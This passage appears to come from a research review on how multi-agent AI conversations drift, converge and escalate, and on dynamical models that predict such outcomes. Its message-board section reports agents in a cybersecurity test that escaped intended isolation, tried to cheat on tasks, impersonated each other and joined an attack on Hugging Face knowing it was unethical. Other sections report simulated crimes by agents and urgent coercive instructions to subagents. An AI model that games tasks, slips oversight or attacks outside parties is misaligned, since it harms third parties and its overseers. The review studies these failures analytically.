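Combining the topic with the ban worked better. In three runs, the copies stayed on climbing and discussed it in detail. But late in the conversation they were tracing how a slipping foot overloads a hand, which then leaves no time to correct the foot. They analyzed a fall much as they normally analyze a plan. The combination seems to have prevented the loop but made the model's habit harder to notice, because the copies applied it to climbing.

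The opening message can matter as much as the instructions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash reached bliss after "Hello!" but not after an arithmetic problem. A task can steer copies away from mysticism but still lead them to escalate in other ways. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive.

### Permission to end the conversation

When Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversation at any time, the copies ended it after about seven turns, usually before it turned spiritual.

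The option to end the conversation therefore seems to cut the usual sequence short without changing its direction. But a copy that knows it can leave might also start to wrap up earlier or write less suggestive messages. Researchers could test this by secretly disabling the exit after the copies try to use it. If the copies still reached bliss at the normal rate, the exit would have prevented it only by ending the conversation before they got there.

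The early endings probably don't come from a general habit of leaving after seven turns. In another test, Anthropic gave Opus 4 the same option with 850 simulated users. The model most often left before turn 7 when users wanted harmful or sexual content or violated someone's privacy, and least often when they wanted help with code, legal questions or explanations. Two friendly copies are closer in tone to the users who wanted help, but they have no unfinished work to keep them talking.

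An exit might also remove many of the farewell loops between copies, since a goodbye could then end the conversation.

A tool for ending the conversation can't solve problems that arise before anyone uses it. The agents in the sales study had such a tool, but many still dropped their roles. In the hotel example, the booking was already complete when the customer welcomed the hotel to its own building, so an immediate exit would have helped. But the battery buyer switched sides mid-negotiation, when there was still a reason to continue.

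### How strong the evidence is for each factor

The effects in this table are relative to the comparison in the second column. "Unknown" means that the experiment didn't measure it.

| Factor | Comparison | Effect on variety | Effect on intensity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing roles in a forum debate | Neutral roles | Endings differ by model either way | Unknown for tone, and stances don't reliably become extreme | Moderate, with many topics but few repeats |
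| Formal debate between copies | Bets after the opening speech | Unknown | Confidence in winning rises | Moderate, with no control for having an opponent |
| Expert teams or a senior leader | Junior agents working as equals | Ideas become less varied | Unknown | Moderate, from one study |
| A different model as partner | Each model with its own copy | Partners become more alike, with no reliable gain for groups | Rises or falls depending on the partner | Moderate for tone, weaker for which model yields |
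| One copy plays a user | Two assistants | More subjects with Grok, still repetitive with Claude | Stays close to the model's usual level | Weak, from individual transcripts |
| Customer and seller roles | Other models and tasks | Speakers often become alike | Unknown | Strong that it happens, weak for copies |
| An assigned task | Free conversation | Unknown | Bliss becomes less common | Moderate for Opus 4, though the partner also changed |
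| A topic plus a ban on habits | A topic or a ban alone | Less repetition | No obvious change | Weak, from three runs of one model |
| Permission to end | A fixed number of turns | Stops before the repetitive phase | Stops before bliss | Moderate, from one model |

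## What has been seen among deployed agents

The experiments so far mostly changed one thing at a time. Agents, which are models that use tools and work over many steps, may get a task, a role, a partner and outside news all at once, and some run for days. A few of these systems have drifted in ways that resemble the results of the experiments.

A well-documented case can show that a pattern occurs in practice, but not how often, because nobody counts the conversations in which nothing odd happened. It can rarely show why the pattern occurred, because nobody ran the same system again with one part changed. Published cases also probably make extremes look more common than they are, because people are less likely to write about two agents that waste money acknowledging each other's messages all night.

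Repetitive exchanges between agents sometimes become news because people retell them as dramatic events. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts how two negotiating agents at Facebook drifted into repetitive strings of words in 2017 while training against each other. The researchers changed the training to keep the language readable, but news reports described a panicked shutdown of an AI that had invented a secret language.

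### A shopkeeper and its manager

The clearest case of two copies becoming extreme at work comes from a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A Claude agent called Claudius ran the shop with help from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius got a manager called Seymour Cash, an agent on the same underlying model. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported back in a Slack channel.

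Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents, Cash and Claudius, had been chatting all night and had moved on to "eternal transcendence". In the published exchange, Cash announces an "ULTIMATE FINAL ACHIEVEMENT" and Claudius replies with a list of confirmations. The word "ultimate" appears eight times in the two messages. The exchange is both narrow and intense, and Anthropic compares it to the bliss pattern in a footnote. But the agents were still talking partly about the shop, celebrating revenue of $527 and an "infinite pipeline" on four continents.

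The exchange also resembles a farewell loop. Cash declares a final achievement, and Claudius answers with a "final response" that invites another acknowledgment. The agents said their achievement took 12 hours and 47 minutes, but Cash was careless with numbers. In another message, it put the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 at $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

A job and a difference in rank were therefore not enough to keep two copies on topic. The time of day may have mattered, because few customers would have been writing to Claudius at night. But Anthropic doesn't compare the daytime messages with the overnight ones, and says only that this happened "sometimes".

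Anthropic eventually stopped the all-night spiritual talk with "more aggressive prompting", a better result than most prompts achieved in the experiments. But the shop also switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during this phase, and Anthropic found no bliss endings in its own tests of the newer generation. Without dates for the two changes, we can't attribute the improvement to the prompting alone.

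Cash, the manager, was also supposed to make Claudius stricter with customers. It denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months in advance, neither agent objected, and Cash called the idea "brilliant". Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. The onion plan is a small example of calm recklessness, which a judge of emotional tone would miss.

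### Urgent instructions to other agents

An agent can also start subagents, further instances that each do part of its task. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic notes that the model's instructions to subagents could be curt and urgent, including the phrase "you might die". The model's explanation was that this tone came from its own earlier wording.

If the model is right, this is self-conditioning, where one sharp instruction makes another more likely. But a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence. Researchers could test the explanation by rewriting the earlier instructions in a neutral tone and sampling the next one many times. They would also need to check whether the subagents' replies become more urgent. If they don't, the rise in urgency comes from the model rereading its own instructions rather than from an exchange between copies.

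### Phrases that spread through simulated towns

Emergence World is a simulation by the New York company Emergence, not a deployed product, but its agents run for weeks in a town where they have jobs, memories, a currency and votes. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that short tests miss behavioral drift and the influence of different models on one another.

The first season had five worlds of ten agents each and lasted 15 days. Four worlds each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mix. The Grok world quickly became extreme. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that its agents committed 180 crimes and died out within four days, while Claude's world was the safest. The Grok agents therefore averaged at least 4.5 crimes each per day. All ten were copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, so the result could reflect how one copy behaves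 in such a town or how ten copies affect each other.

The second season, published in September 2026, ran for 16 days with eight worlds of ten agents each. Seven worlds used a single model and one used a mix of models. This time the researchers looked at language. The table combines figures from SmarterArticles and Fernández de Lis (2026), *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*.

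| World | Messages that human readers couldn't follow | Expression and number of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Almost 55% | |
| GPT-5.5 | About 50% | "clean null", 863 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% | "name-first", 1,065 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | About 20% | "forge-smith", no count given |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Under 5% almost throughout | |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Under 5% almost throughout | "the ledger remembers", about 5,000 |
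| Mixed | No figure given | "cold read", 1,472 |
| Grok 4.3 | World collapsed on day four | |

A "clean null" is a verified absence of a signal, which the agents treated as evidence. Going "name-first" means taking responsibility for a claim by attaching one's name to it, and a "cold read" is a check by someone with no stake in the result. "The ledger remembers" is a warning that past actions will count against an agent. SmarterArticles traces this phrase to an agent running on a Mistral model.

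If all 5,000 uses came from the Mistral world, each agent used the phrase about 31 times a day. That is a lot of repetition, yet people could nearly always understand the messages in that world, so messages can be repetitive without being hard to follow. Intensity is a separate property, which the published figures don't cover. The agents became more alike in one respect, because they adopted each other's stock phrases.

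The mixed world developed a common phrase too, so agents don't need the same weights to converge on one. The counts can't show whether copies converge faster, because the researchers picked these expressions for being striking, and one phrase per world is little evidence about the rest of its vocabulary. Emergence also ran each world only once. The gap between 55% and under 5% is large, but ten agents that read each other's messages are closer to one observation than to ten independent ones.

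Fernández de Lis writes that the Grok world collapsed on the fourth day of the second season, and Angelo gives nearly the same timing for the first season, which used an older Grok model. Grok may have failed the same way twice, but SmarterArticles warns that the two seasons are easy to confuse, so one of the reports could have mixed them up.

In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026) disagrees with the claim in the headline of Fernández de Lis's article that the agents wanted to shut humans out. The Emergence results don't show a wholly new language or any deliberate hiding. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical terms that didn't clearly refer to anything. For example, one Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which makes sense once a reader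 knows that "cold hands" are independent reviewers.

Baronchelli, who has studied such conventions for twenty years, had reason to expect some of this. In a model called the Naming Game, simple agents meet one at a time, propose names and learn from each encounter. Competing names can give way to a single one even though no agent can see the whole group. In a similar experiment with people, one name took over when anyone could meet anyone, while several local names could persist in more restricted networks. The Emergence worlds show that shared terms can form without instructions or rewards for inventing them, though they don't show the sharp change from disagreement to agreement that the model predicts.

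Baronchelli also co-wrote *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), which offers better evidence on how often a new name catches on. It tracks coined names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared, and the phrases that newspapers report come from those few.

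Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had seen it, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. Copying from context would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove copying, because neighbours may also need a word for the same nearby thing. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names did better.

Events in the towns also affected the naming. The names that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, and a burst of new names followed when agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation. Two copies trading farewells have no such events to name. In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different names for the same kind of featureless object. Agents can therefore reliably reach a convention even when nobody could have predicted which one.

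### Rules on a message board

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI developed shared words and rules. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to use a common message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. The test used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model known for its persistence, so the agents were not all copies of one model.

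Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. On the first evening they mostly asked each other questions and made requests. Later they mostly shared information, and they developed a common vocabulary for managing shared resources, including HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer illegitimately. When some agents began impersonating others, a few started signing their messages cryptographically, as Baronchelli describes.

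The rules developed partly from the top down. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed work on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that started with it. The rules did not always work, and some coordination broke down into conflicts.

Activity on the board became both narrower and more reckless. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and roughly 60% of the board's messages and files were about the attack. Unlike the simulated crises, where the damage existed only in the game, this attack targeted a real company. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined the attack. They recognized that it was unethical and outside their task but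 thought it would help the group.

The 90% figure doesn't show what an average agent would do. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and the ones that found the board were mostly already trying to cheat. The exchange can't have caused those agents to start trying.

It probably did cause some of the later ones. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information, and "recruiters" pressed agents to volunteer if they had little budget left. An agent working alone would have little reason to run such experiments. Baronchelli thinks the shared conventions helped the agents organize the attack but didn't cause it.

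Activity on the board fell sharply by the end of July 13. By then many runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and the attack had produced little that helped the agents cheat, so the investigation can't show whether the group would have calmed down on its own. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand full transcripts, far more material than most reports of agent behavior use.

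### Moltbook and its human owners

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents write the posts and replies. Its most radical posts raised the worry that agents might pull each other away from human aims. In an essay about Moltbook in the newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark imagined future agents being "swayed by the alien conversations" they have with their peers.

Proposals for new languages are one kind of radical content that researchers have counted. *AI Agents Tried to Invent a Post-Human Language, And Reinvented Cherokee* (2026), an AI-generated podcast, describes a study of about 232,000 posts from the network's first twelve days. A keyword filter reduced these to about 6,000, and an AI classifier labeled 518 as proposals for a new language, or about one in 450 of the original posts. The figure is second-hand, and the filter would miss proposals that used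 none of its keywords. Even if it missed half of all proposals, they would make up less than half a percent of the posts.

Most radical posts have nothing to do with inventing a language, so the small share doesn't mean the other posts were bland. To find out whether the network narrows, researchers would have to track over time how much posts repeat each other and how many concern the same few topics.

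Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because each agent has a human owner. An owner can write a persona for the agent or tell it to post a manifesto, and the post looks the same as one that grew out of a conversation between agents. Owners may also copy ideas from posts that attract attention, so a topic can spread through people. A better test would be to give new agents identical, neutral instructions, let only half of them read the network, and compare what the two halves post after a week.

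## How well dynamical models predict the outcome

A dynamical model can closely describe a finished exchange between agents and still be useless for predicting the next one, because researchers chose its parameters to match the exchange that had already happened. A stricter test is to fit the parameters on some conversations and then use them, unchanged, to predict others. Researchers then need to compare the errors with those of a simple guess, such as "nothing will change" or "this run will end like the average run", because a dynamical model that can't beat such a guess adds little.

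Whether an exchange will settle, where it will settle and how intense it will be there are separate predictions, and a dynamical model can make one without making the others.

### Forecasting the plateau from the first 50 rounds

Kong and colleagues used the start of each 1,000-round conversation to forecast how far from its opening it would end up. They assumed that the distance rises quickly and then levels off:

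D(t) = L · (1 − exp(−r(t − 1)))

Here D(t) is the distance between round t and round 1, L is the level the curve approaches, and r sets how fast it gets there. With L = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the distance is 0.19 at round 11, 0.26 at round 21 and almost 0.3 at round 51. The researchers fitted L and r to the first 50 rounds of each of the 15 runs, then used the curve to predict the average distance over the last 50. The forecasts missed by 0.060 on average.

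That is almost a third of 0.192, the average late distance in these runs. The comparison is rough because the 0.192 comes from ten-round stretches, while the forecast comes from single rounds, which tend to lie farther apart.

Guessing the average for every run might have done just as well. The late distances behind the 0.192 have a standard deviation of 0.056 across runs, so if they are normally distributed, that guess would miss by about 0.045 on average. This figure also comes from the ten-round measure, so it doesn't prove that the curve is worse than guessing. But the curve's error of 0.060 isn't evidence of predictive skill until someone compares the two on the same measure.

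The correlation between forecast and result is better evidence. It was 0.69, so runs with higher forecasts generally ended farther away. Some of this correlation may only reflect differences between the five models, in which case the average of a model's other runs would also be a good forecast. The error varied by model too, from 0.034 for Phi-4 to 0.102 for GPT-5.6 Terra. All three Terra runs ended farther away than forecast from their first 50 rounds.

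Fitting the curve can't show whether a conversation settles, because the curve assumes that it does. The curve also predicts how far a conversation moves but not in which direction, so a blissful conversation and an endless career plan could both end 0.2 from where they began.

### Agents under social pressure

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of prediction, using more than 10,000 groups of agents. Most groups had 32 copies of one model. Each copy had a different persona for political statements and a different worked example for maths problems. Every question had two possible answers, and the study kept only questions on which the copies' answers varied.

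In each round, every agent voted five times, and its opinion was the average of those votes, on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent then sent its neighbours a two-sentence argument for the side it favoured. Each agent's prompt listed which neighbours it tended to agree with (friendly) and which it tended to disagree with (unfriendly). Agents saw only the latest messages. Each run lasted eight rounds.

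El and colleagues sort the groups into three regimes: indifference (weak opinions), polarization (strong opinions on both sides) and consensus (strong opinions on one side). The average opinion can be the same in the first two, so they also measure conviction, the average of the squared opinions. If half the agents are at 1 and half at −1, the average opinion is 0 and conviction is 1. If half are at 0.2 and half at −0.2, the average opinion is still 0, but conviction is only 0.04.

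Conviction rose for all four models on both types of question. The line between polarization and consensus is less meaningful because the researchers set it separately for each model to make the regimes equally common. For Llama 3.1 8B on political statements, consensus required an average opinion above 0.963. A group with 31 of its 32 agents firmly on one side reaches only 0.94, so it counted as polarized.

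To predict the next round, the researchers assume that agents tend toward whichever answer puts them under less social pressure. Their rule can be written as

P(next opinion is +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h/T)), with h = a·F + b·U + v

F is the sum of the friendly neighbours' current opinions, each counted as +1 or −1, and U is the same sum for unfriendly neighbours. The weights a and b measure the influence of these two groups. The agent's own leaning is v, which the researchers estimate from embeddings of its persona and the question.

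T is the social temperature, the amount of noise in the rule. Suppose a = 1 and an agent has four friendly neighbors, three in favor and one against, with no other influences. Then h = 2, and the agent will be in favor with probability 0.98 at T = 0.5, 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 4.

El and colleagues varied the temperature T only in the fitted formula, not the agents' sampling temperature, which changes how the language model picks words. In the formula, groups stay near an even split above a critical temperature and settle into strong opinions below it. All the fitted rules were below it, which agrees with the rise in conviction. But that agreement is partly built in, because the rules were fitted to groups whose conviction was rising.

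The researchers fitted the rule on half of the questions and eight networks, then tested it on the other half. Their main score, balanced accuracy, gives equal weight to opinions that flip and opinions that stay, so a rule that always copies the current opinion scores 50%. On four new networks, the fitted rule predicted the next round with 75 to 86% accuracy. The table shows a harder test on the same networks, in which the rule predicted all eight rounds from the initial opinions alone.

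| Model and questions | Nobody changes | Agents follow the group average | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, political | 64.0 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, maths | 55.0 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| Gemma 3n, political | 59.3 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 3n, maths | 62.2 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, political | 65.1 | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, maths | 53.2 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, political | 61.7 | 57.4 | 69.5 |
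| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 56.8 | 60.5 | 60.8 |

The fitted rule beats both baselines in all eight rows, but in five of them it leads the better baseline by less than 4 points. Knowing who is connected to whom improves predictions a lot for GPT-4o mini and much less for Gemma. On plain accuracy, which counts every prediction equally, the rule sometimes does worse than a baseline. For Qwen3.5 9B on political statements, predicting that nobody changes was right 74.8% of the time, while the fitted rule was right 71.9% of the time.

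The rule worked well on kinds of networks that were not used to fit it. With GPT-4o mini, its accuracy over all eight rounds was between 60% and 89% on grids and other new structures.

No rule could predict every group's outcome, because chance has too much influence. When El and colleagues ran the same group four times with identical settings, the runs often ended differently. The rule predicts the overall mix of outcomes better, such as how many groups keep their majority and how many reverse it. Its predicted shares were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for maths and 5 for politics.

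Conviction is different from intensity. An agent that calmly gives the same answer to a maths problem five times has the highest possible conviction.

### A pull back toward a resting level

The gain model predicts a resting level whenever the gain is between −1 and 1. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, applied a similar model to assistants that drift from their instructions. They measured drift as the KL divergence between a language model's next-token predictions and GPT-4.1's, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. In one task, a language model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while new instructions pushed it to be chattier.

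Their equation for drift D is

next D = D + f(D) + noise − effect of reminders

where f(D) is the systematic change at that level of drift. To estimate it, they fitted a straight line. In the notation of the gain model, the line is

change in D = c + (g − 1)·D + noise

and the resting level is c/(1 − g). A slope below zero means that high drift tends to fall, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force.

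| Model | Reminders | c | Slope (g − 1) | Implied gain g | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 15.5 | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 15.8 | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 29.2 | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 42.9 | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

These slopes are weak evidence of a restoring force. Random scores that were independent from turn to turn would also give a slope near −1, since an unusually high score is normally followed by a lower one, and the line would explain about half of the variation in the changes. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the slope is −1.05 and the line explains 49%, almost exactly what independent scores would produce. The drift didn't build up over the conversation, but the fit doesn't show that a restoring force was the reason.

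The last row of the table contradicts the theory, because a gain of −1.44 means that any departure from the resting level would change sign and grow by 44% every turn. The likely reason is too little data, since eight turns give only seven changes per conversation. The reminders also came at only two turns, while the line assumes the same rule throughout.

Reminders lowered the fitted resting level for the 8B model but raised it for the 70B model. The evidence that reminders help is stronger in simulated customer-service conversations, where restating the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average drift by 6 to 12% in three models. That result comes from a direct comparison and doesn't depend on the equation. Dongre and colleagues didn't test the fitted lines on new conversations, so the lines' predictive value is unknown.

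### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether agents can agree when they have no reason to prefer either option. Each agent starts with a random choice between two meaningless options. One at a time, agents see what all the others have chosen and choose again. They have no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

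Let m be the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing option B. The probability that the next agent chooses A is approximately

P(m) = ½ · [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. This is the social-pressure rule for a group in which everyone sees everyone and nobody has a leaning of their own.

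Suppose 60 of 100 agents have chosen A, so m = 0.2. The next agent chooses A with probability 0.55 if β is 0.5, 0.60 if β is 1, and 0.77 if β is 3. When the majority is small, agents therefore reproduce the existing split if β is 1, and the majority tends to grow if β is higher.

Full agreement needs a stronger majority force (β), roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. When β is between 1 and this threshold, one option leads but a minority persists. For most models, β eventually falls as the group grows while the threshold rises, so agreement becomes impractical above a certain size. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

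This dynamical model links individual choices to a group outcome unusually well. GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement followed the theoretical curve as groups grew, and the times for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o rose steeply near their predicted limits. But the averages come from five runs or fewer, and the 1,000-agent result comes from a single run. The researchers also had to measure β for each language model and group size, so the formula can't predict a language model's limit without those measurements.

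De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that every model tested follows the same law. An earlier version of the paper makes an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

The limit may also depend on how evenly the group is split. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to the difficulty of noticing a weak majority in a large group. In its analysis, agents follow a 75-to-25 majority perfectly at every group size. If that is right, a group far above the limit could still agree when it starts with a clear majority.

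Agreement can fail in a smaller group too if agents see only their neighbours. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), most Mistral Large agents in the groups that failed to agree had chosen the same colour as their neighbours. Each agent followed its local majority, so the group remained divided.

### Predicting how two different models will end up

Ko and Geiping's debates suggest a simple prediction for mixed pairings, which is that a model will end somewhere on the line between its own usual endpoint and its partner's:

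predicted endpoint = own endpoint + pull · (partner's endpoint − own endpoint)

The value of the pull comes from the mixed debate itself, so the formula describes a known result rather than predicting it. Even with the best-fitting value, the endpoints lie well off the line, although ordinary differences between topics could account for most of the gap.

To make a real forecast, researchers would measure a model's pull with some partners and use it to predict the endpoint with a new one. The baseline prediction would be that the model ends where it does with its own copy. Researchers could test partners' effects on assertiveness in the same way to predict intensity.

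Averaging the individual models' results doesn't predict the outcome well for larger mixed groups. In one of Kong and colleagues' analyses, DeepSeek-V3 ended 0.219 from its opening, GPT-4-mini 0.346 and Phi-4 0.405, an average of 0.323. The mixed groups ended only 0.249 from theirs, much closer to DeepSeek-V3's figure than to the average.

### What each model can answer

| Model | Will it settle? | Where will it settle? | How intense will it be? |
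|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau curve | Assumed | Distance from the opening, without a direction | No answer |
| Social-pressure rule | Predicts that opinions become firm | Which side agents take, with modest accuracy | No answer |
| Restoring force | Suggests that drift stays bounded | An uncertain level of drift | No answer |
| Majority-following rule | Yes, once β is known | Only that the early majority is likely to win | No answer |
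| Self-interaction endpoints | Assumed | Roughly, for mixed pairings | Not tested |

The gain model could fill the last column, since its resting level can represent a level of warmth or hostility. The lines that Perez and colleagues fitted to toxicity and positivity come closest to doing this, but they summarize chains that had already run. A proper test would estimate c and g from some conversations between copies and then predict the intensity of others.

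### When the model, prompt or task changes

The rule needs new parameters for each model. In El and colleagues' fits, the weight on friendly neighbours ranges from 0.99 for Gemma 3n to 3.03 for GPT-4o mini. They refitted the rule for a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash. It predicted the next round with 80 to 82% accuracy, so the form of the rule seems to carry over to newer models. Over all eight rounds of the maths questions, however, following the group average did better than the rule (70.9% against 67.4%).

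A new version of a model can also change how these conversations end. The bliss ending disappeared from Anthropic's tests in the generation after Claude Opus 4.1, so a forecast based on the older model would have been badly wrong.

Prompts can have an equally large effect. With all five models tested in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026), two communities with opposing views moved closer together by default but stayed apart when the prompt gave the agents a confirmation bias. How strongly agents responded to their neighbours didn't reliably predict how closely they would agree. DeepSeek's agents responded almost three times as strongly as Claude's, but Claude's ended up much closer together when every agent could see every other.

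How well these rules predict the outcome depends on the task, because researchers fitted them to narrow situations. They fitted the plateau curve to exchanges between copies given no topic, and the social-pressure and majority-following rules to choices between two answers. None of these rules has predicted the course of a free conversation between two copies from its opening message.

The order in which agents reply can make a rule predict poorly. In El and colleagues' main experiment, all the agents updated at once. When GPT-4o mini agents updated at random times instead, the original form of the rule correctly predicted 63% of opinions on political statements in new networks, while assuming that no agent changed its opinion gave 77%. A version that also estimates how often agents update reached 78.5%. Two copies in a conversation take turns, so the original rule would probably need a similar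 correction to work for them.
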